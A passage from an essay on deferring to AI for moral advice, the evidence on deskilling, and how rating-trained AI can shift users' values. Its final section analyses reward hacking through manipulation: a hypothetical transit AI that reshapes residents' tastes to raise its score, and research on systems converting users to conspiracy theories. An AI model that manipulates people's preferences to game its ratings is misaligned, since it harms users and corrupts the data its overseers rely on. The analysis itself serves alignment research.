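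People who sign a document remain responsible for it even if a machine wrote it, but they don't always check it. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) mentions users who had chatbots write legal briefs and filed them without checking that they were accurate.

People are still responsible when they defer to a machine. The daughter is responsible for choosing a good adviser, as she would be if she hired a nurse, and a law could make the developer pay for harm caused by bad advice. That covers blame and compensation, but it still leaves the man without anyone who weighed his safety against his wishes and can explain the decision to him. A better machine would make such nights on the kitchen floor rarer, but when one did happen, no one could give him that explanation. Rubin's doubt about making robots more responsible so that people can be less responsible therefore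 applies even to a machine that is nearly always right.

### Choosing as part of a life

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice. He wrote that those who let the world choose their plan of life need no faculty except ape-like imitation. Mill allowed that such people might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, but asked what their comparative worth as human beings would be. His argument therefore applies to people who defer to a machine, even if the machine is right.

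Suppose the daughter is also wondering whether to give up her job to look after her father, and the machine correctly tells her that she should. To reach that conclusion herself, she would have to weigh her work against time with her father in his last good years, and find out how much each matters to her. If she defers, she may spend those years just as well, but she will be acting on a judgement she didn't make.

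An older version of this idea comes from Aristotle. As Yang recounts, Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry that AI will displace practical wisdom, the capacity to judge well in particular situations. For Aristotle, using that capacity is part of a flourishing life as well as a means to one. An essay from the Cosmos Institute finds a similar idea in Adam Smith, who thought that people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. They have to do this imagining themselves. The essay gives the example of a parent trying to explain to a small child why he can't take a friend's toy when the friend has two. A chatbot would probably give a better explanation, but parent and child both learn something about fairness by struggling to find one.

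One good reply is that choosing whom to trust is also a choice, and a busy person has to make it often. Finding the right bin for a cup exercises none of the faculties Mill valued, and someone who leaves such matters to a machine has more time for decisions about work and family. Another good reply uses Mill's own view that individuality is one of the elements of well-being. A machine that judged well would give weight to individuality, so on a question such as whether to give up a job, its best advice might sometimes be that the person should decide for herself. But this second reply concedes Mill's main point, because a machine that chooses for her can't give her the good of having chosen for herself.

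### Noticing when the adviser is wrong

People who stop judging for themselves may also be unable to tell when the machine has made a mistake. The value of this ability depends on how well they can use it. If the daughter's mistakes and the machine's are independent of each other, 100 yes-or-no questions divide like this:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Daughter right** | 63 | 7 |
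| **Daughter wrong** | 27 | 3 |

A person and a machine disagree on 34 questions, and the machine is right about 27 of them. If she always sides with it, she makes 10 mistakes, including 3 on questions they both get wrong. If she sometimes overrules it, catching 5 of its 7 errors but also rejecting 3 of its 27 correct answers, she makes 8 mistakes. If she catches only 3 errors and rejects 6 correct answers, she makes 13. Overruling the machine reduces her mistakes only if she is nearly four times as likely to do it when the machine is wrong as when it is right. With a machine that was right 99 times in 100, she would have to be about 42 times as likely, which few people could manage.

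The better the machine, the less a person loses by no longer acting as a check on it. But without agreed answers to score the machine against, people have to use their own judgement to estimate its accuracy. If the machine learned from human verdicts, its mistakes will also tend to match its users' mistakes, so agreement between machine and user will be weaker evidence that they are right than the table suggests.

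One person can safely defer while others keep checking. Landes and colleagues describe the philosopher Iskra Fileva's argument that this is a kind of free-riding. Communities work out moral questions together, and Fileva thinks each member has a duty to contribute their own reasoning, partly because priests, parents and philosophers can be misguided. The same presumably applies to machines.

### Which losses a perfect machine would leave

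We can separate the losses that matter only because of their results from those that may matter in themselves by imagining a machine that is never wrong and always available.

| What the person gives up | What the perfect machine makes good | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Moral understanding | Mistakes in new cases | Seeing why an act is right, as part of virtue |
| Acting for one's own reasons | Wrong actions | Moral worth, and feelings that fit the action |
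| Responsibility | Errors that someone must answer for | A person who made the judgement and can explain it |
| Authorship of one's life | Plans that turn out badly | Having chosen the plan |
| Noticing the adviser's errors | The need to notice them | Perhaps a duty to take part in moral reasoning |

The losses in the last column look small in any one decision. Few people would let a frail man come to harm to give their own conduct more moral worth, and someone who did would seem to care more about their own virtue than about him. Howell concedes that the risk of doing wrong may almost always outweigh these losses, which seems right for single cases.

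If each decision is considered separately, deferring to a sufficiently good machine always looks like the better choice, but the losses build up. A person gives up little by deferring about the care home, but someone who has deferred on every serious question for thirty years has hardly any moral life of their own, though they may have hurt fewer people and lived more comfortably. This seems to me a real loss, but theories of welfare disagree about it. A hedonist would count it only if it made the person's experience worse, and a desire theorist only if the person wanted to run their own life. An objective list theory could include autonomy as a good whether or not the person wanted it. Better evidence about the machine's accuracy would not settle which theory is right, so deciding how much to defer also requires a bridge premise about what benefits people.

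### Questions of fact and questions of value

Most of these losses arise when people defer to the machine on questions of value. If the daughter asks it whether care homes reduce falls, she gives up very little by accepting the answer. She doesn't need to know fall rates to be a good daughter, researchers can check the figures, and she still has to decide what to do about them. But if she asks whether greater safety is worth her father losing his home and accepts the answer, she lets the machine make that judgement for her.

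This weakens the comparison with doctors. A surgeon says what an operation is likely to do, and the patient decides whether to have it. Patients sometimes ask what the surgeon would choose, but consent rules leave the final decision to the patient. So our ordinary trust in doctors is mainly a precedent for deferring about facts.

The two kinds of question are hard to separate in real advice. "He would be better off in a care home" combines a forecast with a standard of what is good for him. "The risk is high" includes a view about how much risk is acceptable. Even a list of facts depends on someone's view of which facts matter. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that a practical adviser, unlike Firth's ideal observer, needs some criterion for selecting relevant information. If a machine reports fall rates but leaves out how often residents see their old friends, its report already gives safety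 more weight than friendship.

A machine can partly separate predicting outcomes from judging which ones matter more. Suppose a woman is deciding whether her father should move to a care home. His chance of a serious fall in the next year is 30 percent at home and 15 percent in the care home, but his friends would visit every week at home and only once a month in the care home. A machine could give her both comparisons, show that the first favours the care home and the second favours staying at home, and leave the decision to her. Someone would still have chosen to compare falls and visits, but she could ask about other things. This works less well when she wants to be told what to do, as she might at midnight after his third fall.

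### Advisers built on the user's own values

Giubilini and Savulescu designed their artificial moral adviser to leave value judgements to the user. The user either states some principles or answers questions about what would be appropriate in various situations, and the software works out a set of rules from this input. It then gathers facts and ranks the available options by how well they fit those rules. The user can reject its advice. Someone who cares about animals could ask for a restaurant that serves only humanely raised meat. They could also share the adviser with a partner, so that it considered both people's values. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that the adviser would increase people's autonomy by helping them live more successfully by their own standards.

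The adviser would sometimes give unwelcome answers. It might tell a committed utilitarian to give away half their income, who might then decide to give a third or conclude that utilitarianism demands too much. Giubilini and Savulescu count this as a benefit because it pushes people towards what Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

They also want moral experts to install basic filters to stop malicious users from getting help with killing or stealing. They accept that the filters would give the wrong answer in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified. They hope, too, that the adviser might eventually lead users towards a more objective morality, and even try to persuade them. These additions may be reasonable, but each moves the adviser further from the user's own values.

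Landes and colleagues doubt that many users would rethink anything. People tend to believe their own moral values are better than other people's, so they would readily trust a machine that applied those values, and might feel their moral work was finished once they had set it up. The principles they gave the machine would also go out of date. If the daughter told the adviser last year that independence matters most, it will keep recommending independence after she has seen how frightened her father is at night. And if the machine broke down, she would be no better at judging than before she had it.

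A later proposal, iSAGE, is meant to track such changes. It is a language model, trained on a person's views and past decisions, that infers how their values are shifting and reports this to them. To do so, it has to distinguish a change of values from a run of mistakes, and a record of decisions can't show which has occurred without further assumptions.

### Advisers that ask questions

In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic adviser, which helps people reason without telling them what to conclude. It supplies facts, asks people what they mean by a word, points out contradictions and possible biases, and suggests how to carry out a decision once they have made it. It might ask the daughter how her father can be capable of deciding where to live if she thinks he can't judge the danger of the stairs.

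Landes and colleagues support this design by comparing two ways of learning that it is raining. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, in which case her belief depends on his reliability. Landes and colleagues call a machine that works this way an authority machine. Rahij can also point at the window, so that Sonja sees the rain for herself. A machine that works this way is an inspiration machine, and it can be useful even when it is unreliable. If Rahij jokes that Sonja's statistics are wrong, she may check them and find a real mistake.

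Questions can also imply instructions, as Landes and colleagues recognise. "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" steers the user towards the pizza. Users have to take the adviser seriously enough to think about its questions, but not so seriously that they treat it as an authority. They also have to want the extra work, but people mostly expect digital assistants to save them effort.

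Another drawback of the design is that it can lead to more mistakes than deferring would. Suppose good questions raise the daughter's record from 7 right in 10 to 8. Over 100 decisions, she would make 20 mistakes, compared with 10 if she had deferred. She might think the extra understanding is worth ten more mistakes, though her father might not. An adviser could prevent some of these mistakes by answering directly when a decision is urgent or someone else's safety is at stake, and asking questions when there is time.

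Landes and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds and report no trial of a Socratic adviser. They do cite a study in which professional Go players improved after observing how AI systems played, which shows that people can learn from a machine that is better than they are. But those players watched the machine's moves rather than answering its questions, and winning is a clear measure of skill at Go. Anyone testing a moral adviser would first have to decide what counts as improvement. Landes and colleagues look for better motives, so a user who reached more correct verdicts without caring more about other people would not count as improved.

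### Developers' published rules

Most people who ask for moral advice use general chatbots, whose makers publish descriptions of how the chatbots should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announced guidance based on five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and reports that OpenAI added new default behaviours to support it.

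However, the Spec is founded on faithfulness to human intent, which can conflict with agency. When the daughter asks at midnight just to be told what to do, a direct answer follows her intent, but a list of considerations may do more for her ability to choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in hard cases.

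Anthropic trains its Claude models using an equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* allows users to rely on Claude for some tasks, but treats it as important whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. This test is attractive because it separates tasks that most people would happily leave to a machine, such as recycling, from decisions that many would not want to have left to it, such as where their father lived. But to apply the test, Claude has to predict what a user would think after reflecting. Yudkowsky wanted a machine to make a similar prediction for all of humanity, although here the user can at least say that the prediction is wrong.

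Neither document shows that the models behave as it describes. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may fall short of the constitution. To find out whether such rules protect people's judgement, researchers have to examine what happens when people use the models, as Anthropic did with 1.5 million conversations in *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026).

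## Whether reliance on AI weakens people's own judgement

A company can count how often people ask its chatbot for moral advice, but it is much harder to find out whether those people become worse at judging for themselves. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. He credits the idea to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who developed it in 2015. Vallor took the term from debates about factory automation, which had made machinists' practical knowledge less valuable. She thought new technology could also strengthen moral skills, though market forces were not pushing that way.

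### From less practice to more dependence

The argument assumes that moral judgement is partly a skill. The woman deciding about her father's care has to notice that he goes quiet whenever someone mentions his driving, weigh his pride against other people's safety, and choose a good moment to talk to him. People improve at such things by trying them, getting some wrong and seeing what happens. If she asks a chatbot each time and follows its advice, she gets less practice, so her skill declines or never develops, which gives her more reason to ask the next time.

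Suppose again that she would answer 7 in 10 of these questions correctly and the machine 9 in 10. By asking the machine, she avoids 2 mistakes in every 10 questions. If two years of asking reduce her own record to 6 in 10, she avoids 3. Each decision to ask is sensible given her skill at the time, and it gives her slightly more reason to ask again. A series of sensible decisions could therefore leave her unable to manage without the machine.

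Any of these steps could fail to happen. She may get plenty of practice at work, or give the AI only the easy questions. Her skill might decline very slowly, or come back within a few weeks when she needs it.

In *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, Ferdman (2025) describes a skilled person as someone who starts an activity deliberately and adjusts it along the way. Ferdman argues that this control comes from practice with many particular cases, including failures, usually alongside a mentor who also passes on the belief that the skill is worth having. Ferdman worries that people who let an assistant organise their days and goals will get used to following plans and stop forming them.

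Ferdman thinks the main cause is people's surroundings, and that it is unrealistic to expect individuals to resist through willpower. Willpower is an ability that needs exercise, and an assistant that is always available and always offers to do more gives people little reason to exercise it. Ferdman calls surroundings "capacity-hostile" if they offer few occasions to use an ability and discourage people from looking for more. A single labour-saving device, such as a washing machine, removes drudgery and frees time for better things without creating such surroundings. The danger comes when machines take over writing, planning, navigation and decisions all at once.

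In an office where every manager has an AI assistant write the difficult messages, a new manager who wants to learn how to tell someone that they have lost their job has nobody to watch, and may not see why anyone would bother to learn. Advising this one manager to use AI less would not help much. Hovd (2023) focuses even less on individuals, arguing against Vallor in *Tools of war and virtue* that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stunting people's moral traits.

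Ferdman claims only that assistants might create a capacity-hostile environment for people who come to depend on them heavily. Researchers have to measure whether people do depend on them this heavily and whether their skills suffer.

### How often people hand over value judgements

Estimates of how many people ask AI for advice vary with the product and the method. OpenAI's internal figure for life advice was about 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations. A 2025 report that Ferdman cites ranked "organizing my life" and "finding purpose" second and third among all uses of language models. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the full study behind Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations, found that software development made up about 40 percent of conversations with Claude.

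Sharma and colleagues define a conversation with a chatbot as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions a worse fit with those values. This is narrower than asking for advice, since people can do that and still do all the judging themselves. The researchers could not observe what users valued, so they mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. For value judgements, the potential arises when a user delegates moral judgements to the chatbot, because its values may then replace the user's.

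They sampled consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest. The table paraphrases the levels for value judgements.

| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The chatbot offers several perspectives and helps users clarify their own values |
| Mild | Users occasionally ask for its opinion on values but keep the final say |
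| Moderate | Users regularly ask it to judge right and wrong, for example whether they are a good person |
| Severe | Users systematically leave moral judgement to it, for example by saying they trust only its ethical guidance |

More than 95 percent of the model's grades were within one level of a human marker's, which is a lenient test when there are only four levels.

Severe cases of handing over value judgements made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have between 10,000 and 100,000 severe cases daily. The figures by subject also count false beliefs and scripted actions. Moderate or severe potential for any of these three harms appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1 percent of those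 about software development.

In a typical severe case, a user asked whether they were in the wrong or whether their partner was manipulating them. The chatbot called the partner toxic or narcissistic and told the user to leave, and the user accepted this. Users had nearly always asked for a verdict, but the chatbot rarely asked what they themselves thought was acceptable in a relationship.

Signs of actual harm were much rarer. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 percent they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the chatbot had written and immediately regretting it. Sharma and colleagues detected no actual distortion of value judgements in this sample. However, their method relied on users recognising the harm within the same conversation, and users who had absorbed a chatbot's values would have no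 reason to complain.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average, for each of the three kinds of harm. Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted or judged against their own values, probably because those signs often included regret. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

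None of these figures measures a loss of ability. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) writes the missing quantity as:

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

K₀ is what a person can do without help at the start, and K₁ is what they can do without help after a period of using AI. A transcript contains neither, because it records only what the person and the chatbot produced together. Two women might have identical conversations about whether their partners are manipulating them, yet one learns to recognise manipulation by herself while the other learns to ask the chatbot.

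It is also unclear whether reliance on AI is a cause or an effect of weakened judgement. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and potential harm was more common when users were more vulnerable and when they relied more on the chatbot. Someone whose marriage is collapsing may hand over decisions because they have already lost confidence in their own judgement.

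Sharma and colleagues distinguish disempowerment from loss of ability. A person who lets a chatbot write a public comment that misstates their views can still write a better one. People can also lose ability without being disempowered. A man whose assistant always gave advice that fitted his values might never have a conversation that counted as harmful, but after ten years he could have had very little practice at judging.

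### What happens to skills that are easier to test

In subjects with right answers, researchers can measure unaided ability directly. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did this at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and some without AI.

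Fan reports that the ordinary chatbot raised students' scores on practice problems by 48 percent, but they then scored 17 percent lower than the group without AI on an unaided exam. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127 percent and caused no detectable loss on the exam. Students who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A mathematics exam can show students that they made this mistake, but people take no such exam on how to treat a brother or an employee.

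Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three trials on fractions and reading comprehension with 1,222 adults. In the better controlled of the two fractions trials, people worked on three easy problems alone, then eleven more with or without GPT-5, then three without it. The AI group solved 71 percent of the last three and the control group 77 percent. An earlier trial found a bigger gap, 57 percent against 74, but its exclusion rules may have left more weak participants in the AI group.

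The results depended heavily on what people had used the AI for:

| Use of AI | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | n/a | 77% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use the AI, so the table cannot prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores, although the groups had done about equally well on the first three problems. The skipped problems matter because moral questions, such as what someone owes an ageing parent, also take persistence. But the overall difference in skipping was significant only in the earlier fractions trial. Participants also earned the same whether or not they answered correctly, so some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI. The session lasted about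 15 minutes.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found similar results in programming. They gave software engineers tasks that used a programming library the engineers did not know. According to Anthropic, there were 52 participants, mostly junior. Those with AI averaged 50 percent on a later quiz, compared with 67 percent for those who coded by hand, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Scores again varied with how people used AI. Engineers who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 percent or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent, according to InfoQ (2026).

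In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85 percent of the 26 students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight after handing it in, compared with 48 percent of the 29 who used AI. At a later test, 41 percent of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4 percent of the others. If moral decisions work the same way, people who have a chatbot reason for them may be unable to explain afterwards why they decided as they did.

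Some studies found benefits. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had access to AI did better on a later test without it. Their advantage was about a quarter of what the other students gained from studying, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. According to Fan's account of the trial, which had 211 participants, students gained most if they asked the AI for explanations. Those who had it write text for them lost their advantage when they no longer had access to it.

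Data covering longer periods also give mixed results. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed signs of relying on AI improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to the teams of two elite contests. The best programmers may use AI to supplement their practice, or the contests, which ban AI, may select people who use it that way.

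There is less evidence about what happens when people accept AI answers without checking them, because this is hard to observe. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper described by FutureEd, examined students on an online learning platform. According to Fan's summary of its findings from 3.2 million interactions, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve after ChatGPT's release. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones. Widespread copying of answers would explain this pattern, but a comparison over time cannot rule out that other changes in those years caused it.

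These students and engineers were mostly learning something new. The best evidence on whether experts lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 highly experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The AI was on for some days and off for others, and the researchers looked only at procedures done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after.

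The drop remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. But the before-and-after comparison was not randomised, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the season or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. The average number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when the doctors used AI. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 percent of patients beforehand, 31.5 percent with AI and 30.0 percent afterwards. From the first period to the last, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the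 same.

An important difference between the studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people work without AI again. But someone who consults a chatbot every day is more like the Polish doctors. The Norwegian study could also have missed a small loss, because it counted only larger growths and some of its less experienced doctors did few procedures in the last period.

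These experiments provide good evidence of a link between taking ready-made answers and learning less, but there is hardly any direct evidence of a link between losing skill and asking for more help. Shi and colleagues found that talking to an AI about feelings made people more willing to choose one later, but they may just have liked the conversation. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Weaker players may have been more likely to ask.

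Moral judgement may also be harder to lose than the ability to do fractions. Few adults come across fraction problems without looking for them, but almost everyone has to decide several times a day whether to be patient, keep a promise or speak up. They usually do so without a phone in hand, so they still get a lot of practice even if they use chatbots.

### How delegation and advice affect moral conduct

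AI can change how people behave without reducing any skill. In 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in which people left reporting to a machine and could earn more by cheating, for instance by misreporting a die roll. According to *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), people asked for more dishonesty when they could give the machine a general goal or examples to learn from than when they had to specify each action. The machines also carried out fully unethical instructions much more often than human agents did.

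A manager who gives an expenses system a vague instruction such as "maximise reimbursements" never has to type a false number, which makes it easier not to think about the lie. A human assistant might refuse, which would give the manager a reason to think again. Delegating to a machine can therefore remove two of the moments when people usually notice they are doing wrong. The experiments do not show that people became worse at noticing, since someone who cheated through a machine might be as honest as before when reporting the next die roll in person.

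*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* describes another way conduct could get worse without anyone losing the ability to judge. In its mathematical model, people choose AI agents to act for them, and each person's moral preferences stay fixed during an interaction. The agents change which preferences are advantageous, and so which ones become more common over time.

Advice from AI can also change people's moral judgements. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which studies reliance on AI advisers, cites an experiment that Sebastian Krügel and colleagues reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. Participants read advice from ChatGPT that either favoured or opposed sacrificing one person to save five in a version of the trolley problem. Their judgements moved towards the advice they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it, and they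 underestimated its influence on them.

If either answer to the trolley problem is right, some of these people moved away from it, so they can't all have changed their minds by learning. The flattering replies that Cheng and colleagues tested also left people surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. But friends and newspapers change people's minds too. To show that advice weakens judgement, researchers would have to find that it makes people worse at assessing later advice, which neither experiment tested.

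### How much a loss would matter

Some lost skills hardly matter. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Ferdman agrees that losing the ability to weave baskets or write code may be harmless, and worries only about core capacities, such as thinking, caring for others and persevering. It can be hard to tell which kind of skill a person is giving up. A man who has a chatbot write his condolence letters might just be saving himself some typing, or he might be losing time he would have spent thinking about his friend's grief.

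*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) considers the possibility that people will exchange technical skills for humanistic ones, because handing over routine work leaves them more attention for difficult judgements. It also warns that people who always delegate the same task first, because doing so frees the most attention, will lose that skill even though each decision to delegate was reasonable.

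Supporters of AI advice can also point out that advice teaches. In the trial closest to moral skill, which Fan recounts, Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise communicating with empathy while an AI system assessed their attempts and guided them. Participants improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a very large effect. They wrote their own replies and the AI commented on them, so it gave them more practice instead of replacing it.

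However, making people do all the work can fail. Alsaiari and colleagues, whose study is also in Fan's review, ran a semester-long trial with 329 students that compared AI feedback on what to change with prompts only to reflect. Students who got direct feedback were much more likely to revise their work, and a mixture of the two did best. Beginners often did not know what to do with a question. This is a problem for the Socratic adviser that Lara and Deckers proposed, at least for users with little experience of the decision they face.

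Another reply is that people also judge badly without AI. The woman with the frail father started out getting 7 answers in 10 right. If she drops to 6 on her own but the machine still gets 9, she does better overall than before if she consults it on more than a third of her questions. Someone who cares mainly about the father should welcome that, even though her skill has declined.

This works only for questions she can ask a machine. If her colleague humiliates a trainee in a meeting, she has a few seconds to decide whether to object. She also has to notice that something is wrong before she can ask about it, and the account she gives a chatbot may leave out that the trainee was close to tears. If the ability to notice problems is the first to fade, accurate answers will not make up for the loss.

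People have always asked others for advice and few have lost their judgement as a result, but human advisers get tired, ask what the person thinks, and sometimes refuse to answer. Liu and colleagues compare AI with a mentor who sees that a student has stopped learning and declines to solve the next problem. Current assistants rarely hold back in this way. Developers could train them to, although many users would find it irritating.

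### A study of moral judgement itself

No long-term study seems to have measured whether using AI changes people's moral judgement. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that most work on moral deskilling consists of conceptual papers and narrative reviews. Humanising Machine Intelligence's *TWCF Project Description* describes a project to investigate whether automating moral decisions reduces moral skill, beginning with the philosophical and psychological basis for the claim. For skills in general, Fan concludes that the evidence supports no claim about whole populations in either direction, because the good experiments are small and the large datasets do not record what people can do unaided.

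A useful study would recruit people who regularly face hard decisions, such as new managers or people caring for a relative, and randomly give each of them one of three AI assistants for a year. One would give verdicts on moral questions, another would comment on the user's own answer, and the third would help only with practical tasks. Researchers would test everyone without AI at the start, after six months, at the end of the year, and a month after they stopped using the assistant. The final test would help distinguish a lasting loss from the temporary one that Pedersen and colleagues suspect in the Polish doctors.

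The study would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 16/d² people in each group. A difference of 0.2 requires 400 people per group. A difference of 0.1, which could still matter across hundreds of millions of users, requires 1,600 per group, or 4,800 across three groups, before allowing for dropouts.

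Thoughtful people would disagree about many of the cases, so researchers could not mark every verdict right or wrong. They could describe new situations in ordinary, cluttered language and count how many morally important details people noticed, or change an irrelevant detail to see whether the verdict changed. As Hills's account of moral understanding suggests, they could also ask people to explain a verdict and apply the same reason to a different case. Researchers could include a few settled cases to identify anyone whose answers were consistent but cruel. Colleagues or relatives who did not know which assistant a person had used could report whether that person had become more or less considerate.

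Treating these abilities as signs of good judgement requires a premise linking the two, but people who disagree about care homes could probably accept it. Ferdman's argument raises a more practical difficulty. If skills decline because a whole office stops practising and valuing them, a trial that gives different assistants to people in the same office will miss much of the effect. Researchers would have to assign one assistant to each workplace, and would need many more people to detect the same difference.

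## Effects on public deliberation and on the values later systems learn

A popular chatbot reaches many people, and its effects can outlast the model. Developers train AI systems on what people choose, rate and judge. Some people who take advice from those systems change what they want or believe as a result. Their new choices and ratings go into the data for the next system, which may treat an effect of the previous one as something people wanted all along.

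### A higher score for changing what people want

Suppose a town council lets an AI system set the bus timetable and answer residents' questions about local transport. The system's score is the residents' average monthly rating of the buses, from 0 to 10. Residents like going out at night, and if the system keeps the evening buses, they rate the service 6 every month. It could instead cancel the evening buses, spend the money on making the daytime ones punctual, and use its conversations to praise quiet evenings at home. Residents would rate this service 3 for the first four months, then 9 once they had grown used to staying in.

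Over a year, keeping the evening buses scores 72 points and cancelling them scores 84. Over any period longer than eight months, changing residents' tastes scores higher than serving them. Training favours whatever scores highest, so nobody has to instruct the system to change tastes. When the council later asks residents what they want, few mention evening buses, and a new system trained on their answers would learn that residents prefer to stay at home in the evening.

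Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed such cases mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Most training methods assume that a person's reward function stays the same, but their model lets the AI's actions change it. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one loses the system 100 points but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that earns 100. If the system is scored on Bob's reactions at the time, converting him gives it a net gain from the third step. They also proved a more general result for a simple class of problems: a system's best policy is to change the person if it plans far enough ahead and can keep the changed person more satisfied on average than it could ever keep the original one.

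### Values before and after

An instruction to satisfy people's values does not say which values to use when the system itself can change them. The same year of bus services gets very different totals depending on the answer:

| Tastes used to score the whole year | Keep evening buses | Cancel them and persuade residents |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' tastes at the start | 72 | 36 |
| Their tastes in each month | 72 | 84 |
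| Their tastes at the end | 72 | 108 |

Relying on people's initial tastes protects the evening buses, but it also protects tastes that nobody should want to preserve. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that served his initial preferences would pull him back whenever he began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Retraining the system on Bob's current wishes might not help, because by then he would be asking for more conspiracy theories.

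Judging a system by the tastes people end up with gives it the most freedom to change those tastes. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on ratings resembles this, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. Asking for ratings months later, as in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, exposes false promises but gives an adviser more time to change the customer's standards.

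Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and each either rewarded some unwanted influence or was too cautious to be of much use. Making a system plan only one step ahead rules out slow campaigns like the one against the evening buses, but it still rewards clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. Another objective allows a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as having no AI. This protects Bob, but where the versions disagree strongly, the system may have to do nothing.

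More data about Bob would not identify the right objective. A man who dreads swimming lessons and then comes to love them could produce the same scores as Bob, and most people would be glad that someone had pushed him. The belief that his change is an improvement and Bob's is not is a bridge premise. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing, even though they have no theory of how to do it.

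Williams and colleagues have already observed part of this loop in an experiment where models learned to exploit easily influenced simulated users. How far the loop can go depends on how strongly AI systems change real people's opinions.

### How strongly AI moves opinion

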